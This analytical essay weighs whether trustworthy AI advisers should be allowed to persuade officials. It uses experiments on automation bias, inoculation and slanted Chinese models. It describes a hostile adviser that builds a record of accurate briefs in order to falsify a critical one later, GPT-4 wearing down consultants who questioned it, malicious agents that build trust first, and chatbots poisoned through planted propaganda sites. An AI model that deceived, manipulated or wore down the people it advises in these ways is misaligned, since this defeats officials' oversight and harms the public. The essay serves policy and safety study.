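Checking takes time, and a sensible official does less of it as an adviser's record improves. Suppose an official starts with no idea how often the adviser is wrong. After $n$ correct briefs in a row, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one is wrong at $1/(n+2)$. If a mistake would cost $L$ hours of work, and a check takes $c$ hours and always finds the mistake, then checking is worthwhile while

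$$\frac{L}{n+2} > c.$$

In the table, a mistake in a routine brief wastes 50 hours, and a check takes one hour. A mistake about the grid does harm equivalent to losing 100,000 hours, and a check takes 100 hours.

| Correct briefs in a row | Chance the next is wrong | Hours a routine check saves on average | Hours a grid check saves on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 8% | 4 | 8,300 |
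| 100 | 1% | 0.5 | 980 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 200 |

An official who followed this rule would stop checking routine briefs after 48 correct ones, but would keep checking advice about the grid until the adviser had been right almost 1,000 times. Even that is too trusting if the adviser might be hostile, because the rule accounts only for accidental mistakes. A patient enemy could give accurate routine briefs while planning to falsify a later one, so their accuracy doesn't show that the later brief is reliable.

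So it's reasonable to check routine work less. The danger is that officials won't separate the two kinds of brief this neatly, and will carry the habit of checking less over to briefs about the grid.

Some evidence suggests that people get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in simulated luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

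Both findings concern attention during short, repetitive tasks such as scanning luggage, so they may not apply to a minister making decisions about the national grid. A government could test this by planting errors in an adviser's briefs and recording how many the minister's staff catch each month. If they catch fewer as the run of good briefs grows, and the decline is as steep for important decisions as for trivial ones, the adviser's good record is lowering their guard, which supports the objection. If they keep catching errors in the important briefs and miss more only in the trivial ones, they are probably just saving effort.

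### Civil servants, cadets and caseworkers

The best-known experiments on civil servants found less automation bias than one might expect. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some people that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In samples of 605 and 904 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that people trusted both too much.

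The second experiment also tested whether people accept advice selectively. Whatever the source of the prediction, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A hostile adviser could exploit this by choosing lies that an official already half believes. But the civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think they had become more careful after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

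Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Across all the easier questions with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%, according to the paper's model.

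The cadets may have done better for reasons other than training in using AI. In the practice round, they identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time, against 52% for the civilians, though the analysis adjusts for this. They also took the test in 2025, whereas the civilians took it in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include many people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch, because the number of trials counted is close to the total number of easy questions with AI advice. It therefore may not show that distrust is much more common than excessive trust.

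Less reassuringly, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers interpret this as well-judged trust, but they had chosen at random which recommendations were right, so the claim about testing was no guide to their accuracy. Ministers usually have little to go on except such claims, and a system controlled by a rival could have excellent ones.

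Advice did much more harm in an experiment on caseworkers who help the public claim benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about food aid. Most also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was between 53% and 100% accurate. On the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

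The caseworkers didn't follow the chatbot more as the test went on, which counts against the idea that a run of good advice quickly lowers people's guard. But they could hardly tell whether its advice was good. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04, and they didn't follow good chatbots more than bad ones. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, so the group trusted right suggestions too little as well as trusting wrong ones too much.

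The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, the task and the interface. Ministers answer to parliament, so they may check advice more carefully than these participants did.

### Trusting the next system too

For the objection to hold, either someone must tamper with the grid adviser itself or the minister's trust must pass to a different system. Trust may pass more easily between AI systems than between human advisers, who differ in face and manner. AI systems all communicate in much the same way, and a new chatbot may differ from the last only in its logo. Thousands of British civil servants had to move from Redbox to other assistants within a few months, and they probably already had some opinion of the new ones when they started.

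People sometimes judge several machines as if they were one. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), Keller and Rice had people monitor gauges in a simulated flight task with help from automated aids. When one aid was perfect and another was unreliable, people treated the perfect one as if it were unreliable too.

*Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports a similar effect in government services. In 13 experiments with 3,724 people, participants who learned that one algorithm had failed became more doubtful about another. Participants generalised less from one human's failure to another human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than humans are.

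If so, an AI system's success should also improve the reputation of other systems, although these experiments tested only failures. Costello and colleagues found that people's trust in AI rose after a single conversation with a persuasive model, even one that had misled them. But the transfer of distrust also protects officials, because one exposed fraud could make them wary of every AI adviser. An aligned adviser would then lose influence because of a fraud it had no part in.

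Trust can also spread from one kind of task to another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that because language models are so versatile, people may rely on them too much for emotional support and relationship advice as well as for work. An official who finds an assistant excellent at summarising reports might then ask it which colleague to promote, even though good summaries are poor evidence that it can advise well on promotions.

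An experiment could test this by giving some officials a good AI adviser for several months and then having an unfamiliar system give all the officials bad advice. If trust in the first system carries over to the second, the officials who had the good adviser should accept more of the bad advice than the others, especially when the two systems are similar. If both groups accept about the same amount, that would suggest that trust in an aligned system does little to help a hostile one persuade officials.

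### Losing the ability to judge

An official can remain suspicious of AI and still become easier to fool, because finding flaws in a safety report takes practice. The official loses that practice if an AI adviser always finds the flaws first.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after, a large drop for such a short period. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

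Thinking skills may fade faster than physical ones, and an official's work is almost entirely mental. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

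People may not notice the loss. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood a subject but had learned the least.

Few ministers could ever interpret the test results of a grid control system, so the civil servants who check such things for them would probably be the ones to lose the skill. New recruits might never acquire it. A ministry could test for this by withdrawing the AI adviser for a week and asking staff to look for flaws in a set of reports. If staff who had relied on the adviser for a year did worse than similar staff who hadn't, that would be evidence that relying on it weakens their judgement. Equal performance would suggest that officials' judgement is more durable than the doctors' results imply.

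### Questioning the adviser

The obvious way for a minister to stay on guard is to question the adviser closely. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group staff did this with GPT-4 while using it to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

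When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Under further pressure, it tried a wider range of appeals. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, says people may accept the output because it persuades them or because it wears them down.

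Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of how the model argued than of how well its arguments worked. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a total of 244 consultants. The 72 who tried to validate the answers may have been unusually sceptical. Stephen Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 might have been right to defend a reasonable choice.

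Even so, the study shows a weakness in checking an adviser by questioning it. The adviser controls the answers, and each question gives it another chance to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that discussion helped people tell true claims from false ones better than a bare statement did, so officials should keep asking questions. But they also need a source that the adviser doesn't control, such as the company's engineers or the original test data.

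Longer exchanges may also help a hostile system by giving it time to build trust. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had malicious AI assistants try to steer simulated users towards bad decisions. Assistants that could plan ahead over an extra round of conversation often tried to build trust first by agreeing with the user's goal. The users accepted their advice in 36% of scenarios, against 15% without the extra round. The users were also language models, so this is only weak evidence of how people would behave.

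### Why AI might get a better hearing

Officials may also be less guarded with AI because they think it has no agenda. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,061 people in total. Participants read a message that argued against their own position on a policy issue. Everyone read the same text, but some believed AI had written it and others believed a person had.

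People were more open to the opposing view when they thought it came from AI, according to *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025). They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for similar ones, and they felt less hostile to the other side. They believed that AI was better informed and less biased than a person, and that it wasn't trying to persuade them. Tormala pointed out that this openness could spread false information as easily as true.

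This helps explain why a minister who ignores an opposition politician might listen to an AI adviser making the same case for delay. It may also weaken the objection. If people are open to AI partly because they think it isn't trying to persuade them, telling officials that an AI system is allowed to persuade them should make them more guarded. A system that persuaded them while claiming only to inform them would exploit their openness more.

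Other studies differ on how much the source matters. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that, in the experiment on labelling policy messages with over 1,500 Americans, naming AI as the author had the same effect as naming a human expert. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it.

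These results are compatible. People may listen to AI more readily than to a person from the other side, trust it about as much as they would a neutral expert, and still prefer a human when they have to act. The last case is closest to the minister's and suggests that an AI adviser's advantage may shrink when there is a real decision to make.

### Whether experience could teach resistance

Experience could also have the opposite effect, because officials who deal with AI every day might learn to recognise its tricks, much as experienced ministers learn to discount lobbyists. The best-developed theory of how this could happen is inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the early 1960s. McGuire thought that a weak attack on a belief, together with a rebuttal, would prepare people for a stronger attack, just as a vaccine uses a weakened germ to prepare the body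 for the real one.

McGuire tested beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These were easy to undermine because people had never needed to defend them. Showing people some arguments against a belief and explaining what was wrong with those arguments protected it much better than giving them extra arguments for it, which helped little.

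Two years of sound advice gives the grid minister plenty of experience of AI being right but almost no practice at catching its mistakes. The advice is therefore more like a supply of supporting arguments than a vaccine, and it leaves the minister less prepared to resist a misleading AI.

Deliberate inoculation has measurable effects. Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations over no treatment, which means the average inoculated person was more resistant than about two-thirds of untreated people. The effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements and tested some viewers within a day. The videos improved recognition of the techniques by about 5% on average.

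The protection fades as people forget. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,759 people in five experiments. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster, and reminders helped people retain the protection. An official who took one course on AI manipulation after an election would probably lose much of the benefit before the first budget.

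Researchers have also disagreed about whether inoculation improves people's judgement or just makes them suspicious. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news, and concluded that the games made players more likely to call any news false, even when it was true. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. This matters for officials because general suspicion would also make them reject the grid adviser's correct warning.

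All this research used fixed material, such as posts, headlines and videos. The protection might be weaker against an AI persuader, which can change tactics when someone recognises the one it is using, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. In live conversations, practice made the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues somewhat harder to mislead, but it helped the students studied by Jones and colleagues only when they learned the correct answers.

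Together, these results suggest that people learn caution from using AI only if they find out when it was wrong. The Dutch civil servants may have learned this way, but only after terrible harm to the families involved. An aligned adviser could teach the lesson less harmfully by occasionally giving the minister a brief with a planted error and revealing it the same day. Officials could also write down their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and it would also give officials practice at deciding for themselves.

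### What a direct test would need

A direct test would follow officials over time, first with a good adviser and then with a bad one. Two registered trials come close to this. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), at the University of Stavanger in Norway, examines how earlier AI advice affects people's later judgement. Its participants work through three short management cases online, which is far less exposure than an official would have over two years in a ministry. de Silva (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, describes a trial that gives government officials in Sri Lanka access to an AI platform. The trial measures whether they use more evidence in policymaking, not whether they become easier to mislead.

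A fuller test would randomly assign officials to work for a year with or without a good adviser. All of them would then face a misleading adviser in a realistic exercise, since no government should let researchers deceive ministers about real decisions. Suppose 45% of the officials who had worked without the good adviser would accept a false claim, roughly the share of quiz takers who did so with Claude. The researchers would need about 390 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

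The trial would also need a third group, because nearly everything that might lower an official's guard could happen with an AI system that only answers questions. The caseworkers' chatbot made suggestions without arguing for them, and the Polish doctors' system only pointed out growths. The trial should therefore compare a good adviser that persuades with an equally good one that only gives its view. With three groups, it would need about 1,170 officials. If officials using these two advisers proved equally easy to mislead afterwards, forbidding good systems to persuade would do nothing to keep officials on their guard.

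## When the added risk outweighs the gain

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much easier officials become to mislead. Before letting the grid adviser persuade the minister, a government would also want to know how many persuaders are hostile and how the harm from a bad decision compares with the benefit of a good one. A short formula combines these quantities.

Let $p$ be the share of persuasion attempts that come from trustworthy systems after the government relaxes its rule. Relaxing the rule raises officials' acceptance of good attempts by $A$ and of bad ones by $B$. Each good attempt they accept gains the country $G$, and each bad one costs it $L$. The average gain per attempt is $pAG$ and the average loss is $(1-p)BL$, so relaxing the rule pays only if

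$$p > \frac{BL}{AG + BL}.$$

Suppose $A$ is 0.30, $B$ is 0.15, and a bad decision does five times as much harm as a good one does good. The break-even share of trustworthy attempts is then 71%. If 80 out of 100 attempts are trustworthy, officials accept 24 more good ones and 3 more bad ones, and the country gains 24 − 15 = 9 units. If only 60 are trustworthy, they accept 18 more good ones and 6 more bad ones, and the country loses 30 − 18 = 12 units.

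If officials can't tell good persuaders from bad ones at all, $B$ equals $A$ and the break-even share rises to 83%. If they are good at it and $B$ is only 0.03, the share falls to 33%. These numbers are invented, but the break-even share depends on only two ratios. The odds that an attempt is trustworthy have to exceed $B/A$ multiplied by $L/G$. The first ratio measures how poorly officials tell good persuaders from bad ones, and the second measures how lopsided the stakes are. The table keeps $A$ at 0.30.

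| Rise in acceptance of bad attempts ($B$) | Break-even share if $L = G$ | If $L = 5G$ | If $L = 50G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.15 | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 83% | 98% |

The last column is probably the most realistic for a patient enemy, which would save its lies for a decision like the one about the grid. Even officials who discriminated very well would then need five in six persuaders to be trustworthy.

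### Numbers from the experiments

No experiment has measured how a rule changes what officials accept, but persuasion experiments give rough substitutes for $A$ and $B$. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, people agreed with an answer more often when Claude argued for it than when they worked alone, by 18 points for right answers and 16 points for wrong ones. Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers that argued for an answer with advisers that only stated one.

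| Comparison | $A$ | $B$ | Break-even share if $L = 5G$ | If $L = 50G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude arguing, against no adviser (Liu and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 82% | 98% |
| Paid humans arguing, against no adviser (Liu and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 67% | 95% |
| AI arguing, against AI stating an answer, listener opposed (Jones and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 59% | 93% |

The bottom row is the best experimental evidence for letting AI systems argue, though the comparison is imperfect. The stakes matter more than the choice of experiment. How well officials discriminate makes a real difference for ordinary decisions, but for the largest ones, almost every persuader must be trustworthy in all three rows.

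### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out how attackers respond to the new rule. In the example with 80 trustworthy attempts and 20 hostile ones, suppose officials accepted 10% of hostile attempts under the old rule and accept 25% now. If rivals notice this and make 30 attempts instead of 20, their successes rise from 2 to 7.5. The extra mistakes do 27.5 units of harm, more than the 24 units gained. Relaxing the rule would still have passed the test, because 73% of attempts are trustworthy.

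Averages also hide losses from which a country can't recover. Suppose each bad attempt that officials accept has a 1% chance of giving a rival lasting control of a ministry. If officials accept 3 more bad attempts per 100, they accept 30 more per 1,000, and the chance that at least one of those 30 gives a rival control is about 26%. The country would then also lose the benefit of later good advice. But irreversible harm can also be a reason to allow persuasion. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological change to force many decisions that are hard to reverse, and a good adviser might prevent the worst of them.

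Relaxing the rule once may also make it easier to relax again, for the reasons Volokh gives. In the 80-to-20 example, the country gains 0.09$G$ per attempt, so damage to later rules would outweigh the gain if it exceeded that amount. Nobody knows how to estimate this damage. Relaxing the rule might even improve later rules, if an early scandal led to better ones.

### How many attempts are hostile

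Nobody has counted how often AI systems try to persuade officials, so any value of $p$ is a guess. $p$ is the trustworthy share of the systems that try to persuade, not of all systems. Suppose again that 5% of the systems advising governments are hostile and half of those try to persuade. If 5% of aligned systems also try, 66% of persuaders are trustworthy, which is below the break-even share of 71%. If 30% of aligned systems try, 92% of persuaders are trustworthy. A broad exception therefore passes the test and a narrow one fails. This seems backwards, and it happens because the formula keeps $B$ the same in both cases, whereas a narrow exception would probably lower officials' guard less.

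Plenty of evidence shows that states use AI to influence politics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. One cluster produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for families' higher electricity bills. OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate, so an official could hear the same complaint from a worried voter and from a foreign state. In October, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives had even used the chatbot to update their bosses, which helped to reveal Russia's part in campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it.

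OpenAI could catch these people because they used its product. If a state ran its own model, OpenAI would have no account to ban. But the operatives were people using AI for public campaigns, which is quite different from an AI adviser trying to persuade a minister, so the cases are better evidence of hostile intent than of $p$.

Other campaigns may target the AI systems themselves. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). If this works, a rival could mislead the minister through an honest AI adviser that drew on the rival's pages.

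Researchers disagree about how well it works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test that put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, in which only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The paper criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, also found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

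GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, reports a far higher figure in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It chose contested topics that mainstream news had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

These results are compatible if chatbots do well where good sources exist and badly where almost all the available sources are hostile. The 2025 audit also suggests this, since nearly all the chatbots' citations of the Pravda network came in response to very specific questions. Ministers often ask such questions. For example, few journalists will have written about how a new grid control system behaves in a cold January, and a rival could publish a few technical-looking pages about it.

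AI tools can also be unreliable on breaking news. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused a Senate candidate, James Talarico, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it.

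### States that shape the models

A government can also influence a model while a company is building it. Since 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing public services that could sway opinion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan about 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%.

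About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. Two other Chinese models did no worse than the foreign ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the rules had an effect, but Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove it.

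The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar slant in DeepSeek's models. On politically sensitive questions, they gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The most secure DeepSeek model was also 12 times more likely than US models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task, so a third party might be able to take over an adviser built on it. NIST, the center's parent agency, later published results for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An official who tested it only in English would therefore have missed most of the slant.

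The slant also reaches other countries' affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned in 2026 that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" on matters of Estonian security, according to the think tank CEPA. Building a new product on a Chinese model may not remove the slant. Developers struggled to remove it in tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from DeepSeek that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, while DeepSeek itself claimed there was no evidence of the camps.

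*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, cites reports of state intervention outside China, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. It also cites Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with. Grok is one of the chatbots that Hegseth announced for the Pentagon's network, so officials may have to worry about a company owner's opinions as well as a foreign state's.

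This evidence doesn't show that every slanted model is a hostile persuader. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that the views models expressed of political figures, including those of American models, varied with the region and language the models came from. Refusing to discuss Liu Xiaobo is also different from persuading a minister. The evidence makes it unreasonable to assume that $p$ is close to 100%, but it isn't precise enough to establish whether $p$ is 60% or 95%, and the right policy often depends on where $p$ falls in that range.

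### The case for letting good systems persuade

Hostile systems won't obey a rule against persuasion, so it may restrain only aligned ones. The rule can still protect officials if it leads them to refuse persuasion, but they have to recognise it first. A rival's system would probably disguise its persuasion as an answer to a question or a summary of a report. If the minister accepts 25% of such attempts with or without the rule, $B$ is zero, and relaxing the rule is worthwhile no matter how few persuaders are trustworthy.

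This is a real argument for persuasion, and clear advice alone doesn't answer it. A low $B$ may mean that officials discriminate well, or that the rule never protected them. Still, the argument works only if the rule is almost useless. If $A$ is 0.30 and a bad decision does fifty times as much harm as a good one does good, even a $B$ of 0.01 puts the break-even share at 63%.

A related argument is that if aligned AI stays silent, rival AIs will persuade officials unopposed. Something like this has already happened to the text that AI models learn from. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state media, a category that includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets. In English-language web data, the government-controlled outlets' share of these articles rose from 39% in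 2013 to 93% in 2025.

Most of the last jump, from about 60%, happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers. The controlled outlets did little to cause it. State media of all kinds made up well under 1% of the data, so the jump didn't flood the models with propaganda, but it shows how quickly the mix can change when one side withdraws.

But the publishers withdrew everything, whereas an AI adviser that doesn't persuade can still give the minister its view, the test results and the reasons for delay. It can also point out that a rival's figure is false and show where the correct one comes from. This gives the minister something to check, and doesn't require the adviser to campaign for a particular decision. Exposing falsehoods isn't perfectly safe, because a hostile system can make false accusations too, as in the forum essay's story about the loyal aide, where the lie was presented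 as an exposure.

Adding good persuaders to balance bad ones might not help the minister much. Li and colleagues asked four older AI models which country owned various disputed territories, and gave them state media articles to consult. When the articles came from all the countries claiming a territory, rather than just one, the models' answers were more consistent across languages but less likely to match Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. Ministers may be better at weighing competing sources, but they have much less time to read them.

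Restraint is harder to defend when officials ignore a warning. Suppose the adviser states the danger once, the minister ignores it and the grid fails in January. If the adviser could have changed the minister's mind but chose not to, it would share some responsibility for the blackout. Anyone who defends restraint has to accept that it will sometimes lead to outcomes like this.

How often the added risk outweighs the gain depends on how much persuasion adds to clear advice. If advice with reasons already achieves 20 of the 30 points in $A$, persuasion adds only 10. If persuasion still adds 15 points of risk, the break-even share rises from 71% to 88%. If the added risk also falls by two-thirds, to 5 points, the share stays at 71%. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that reasons matter a great deal, but it didn't include an adviser that gave its reasons once and then stopped,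 which is the comparison needed to assess the minister's case.

### When officials stop listening

Officials can also resist persuasion too much. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that once AI can argue well for anything, people will become stubborn and reject good arguments along with bad ones. They think the biggest risk from new ideas may be that society fails to take the important ones seriously. Suppose 90 out of 100 persuasion attempts are trustworthy, officials would otherwise accept 30% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones, and $L$ is five times $G$. If $G$ is one unit, refusing every attempt avoids 7.5 units of harm but gives up 27 units of benefit.

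Even so, officials' stubbornness is a weak reason to let AI systems persuade them. In Forethought's account, people grow stubborn because they know that AI can make a good case for anything, and AI systems allowed to persuade officials would keep reminding them of this. The remedies MacAskill and Moorhouse describe include AI systems that check facts, point out manipulation by other AIs, and earn trust with forecasts that people can later verify. An AI adviser could do all of this without trying to persuade officials.

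Exaggerated warnings about hostile AI can also make officials stubborn. Alarm about disinformation can lower people's trust in credible news, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, according to the study that found the 5% figure for chatbots. A ministry that tells its staff to distrust all AI output would help a rival reduce their trust in accurate information.

The argument for letting aligned AI persuade stubborn officials is stronger when a true idea sounds absurd. Stating such an idea plainly may never be enough, and an official who has learned to dismiss strange claims will dismiss it too. Persuasion could help, but allowing it would also help false claims that sound absurd.

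### What happens when AI only discusses

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how AI affects people's views when it has no instructions to persuade. It compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. The change shows roughly how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider the matter.

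The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the AI as a discussion partner. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the AI had changed their views.

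On average, opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This pattern held for both the general political questions and those about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The shifts were smaller than in earlier studies where researchers told AI models to persuade.

This result supports giving clear advice, since an official can apparently learn something useful from discussing a decision with an AI system that isn't trying to persuade them. It isn't evidence for persuasion, because the researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone. It also doesn't show that the new opinions were correct, since a deliberative poll is a fair process that can still reach a wrong answer. Just over half of the proposals were about chatbots themselves, and none resembled a technical decision with a deadline.

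The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But after the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out, although the difference from the travel group could have been chance, and the gap between the parties hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. If they are right, a minister who wants to avoid a costly delay could come away from such a conversation more certain that the delay is unnecessary.

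DeepSeek V3.1 was one of the six models, which all had very similar effects on people's views. Participants found it accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. These results are reassuring about how DeepSeek handles questions such as American tax policy. But an official who had tried all six models on such questions would have had no reason to treat DeepSeek differently, even though earlier DeepSeek models had misled people about subjects that matter to the Chinese government.

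## Whether safeguards can separate trustworthy persuasion from the rest

An official who can't tell DeepSeek from five other models by talking to them needs help from outside the conversation. Governments could label what AI systems write, make advisers argue against each other, have outsiders inspect them or restrict how they behave. To help the grid minister, a safeguard has to stop bad persuaders more often than good ones. If it only makes officials more careful in general, the country loses good advice along with the bad. It should also make breaches easy to see, as New York's parking tickets did.

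### Labels

Labelling is the simplest safeguard, and the EU's AI Act already requires labels on some AI-generated content. In the experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

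The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed that shift by only 0.1 points, even though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Allowing for chance, the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect.

The researchers collected the data in 2024, chose policies that few people felt strongly about, and corrected factual errors in the messages. They called the AI an expert, so a less flattering label might reduce persuasion more. Older people were about three points less persuaded by messages labelled as coming from AI than by those labelled as coming from a human.

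Labels seem to work better on pictures than on text. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument for delaying the grid deployment doesn't depend on who wrote it. The news site The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI authorship made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible, which would help hostile persuaders.

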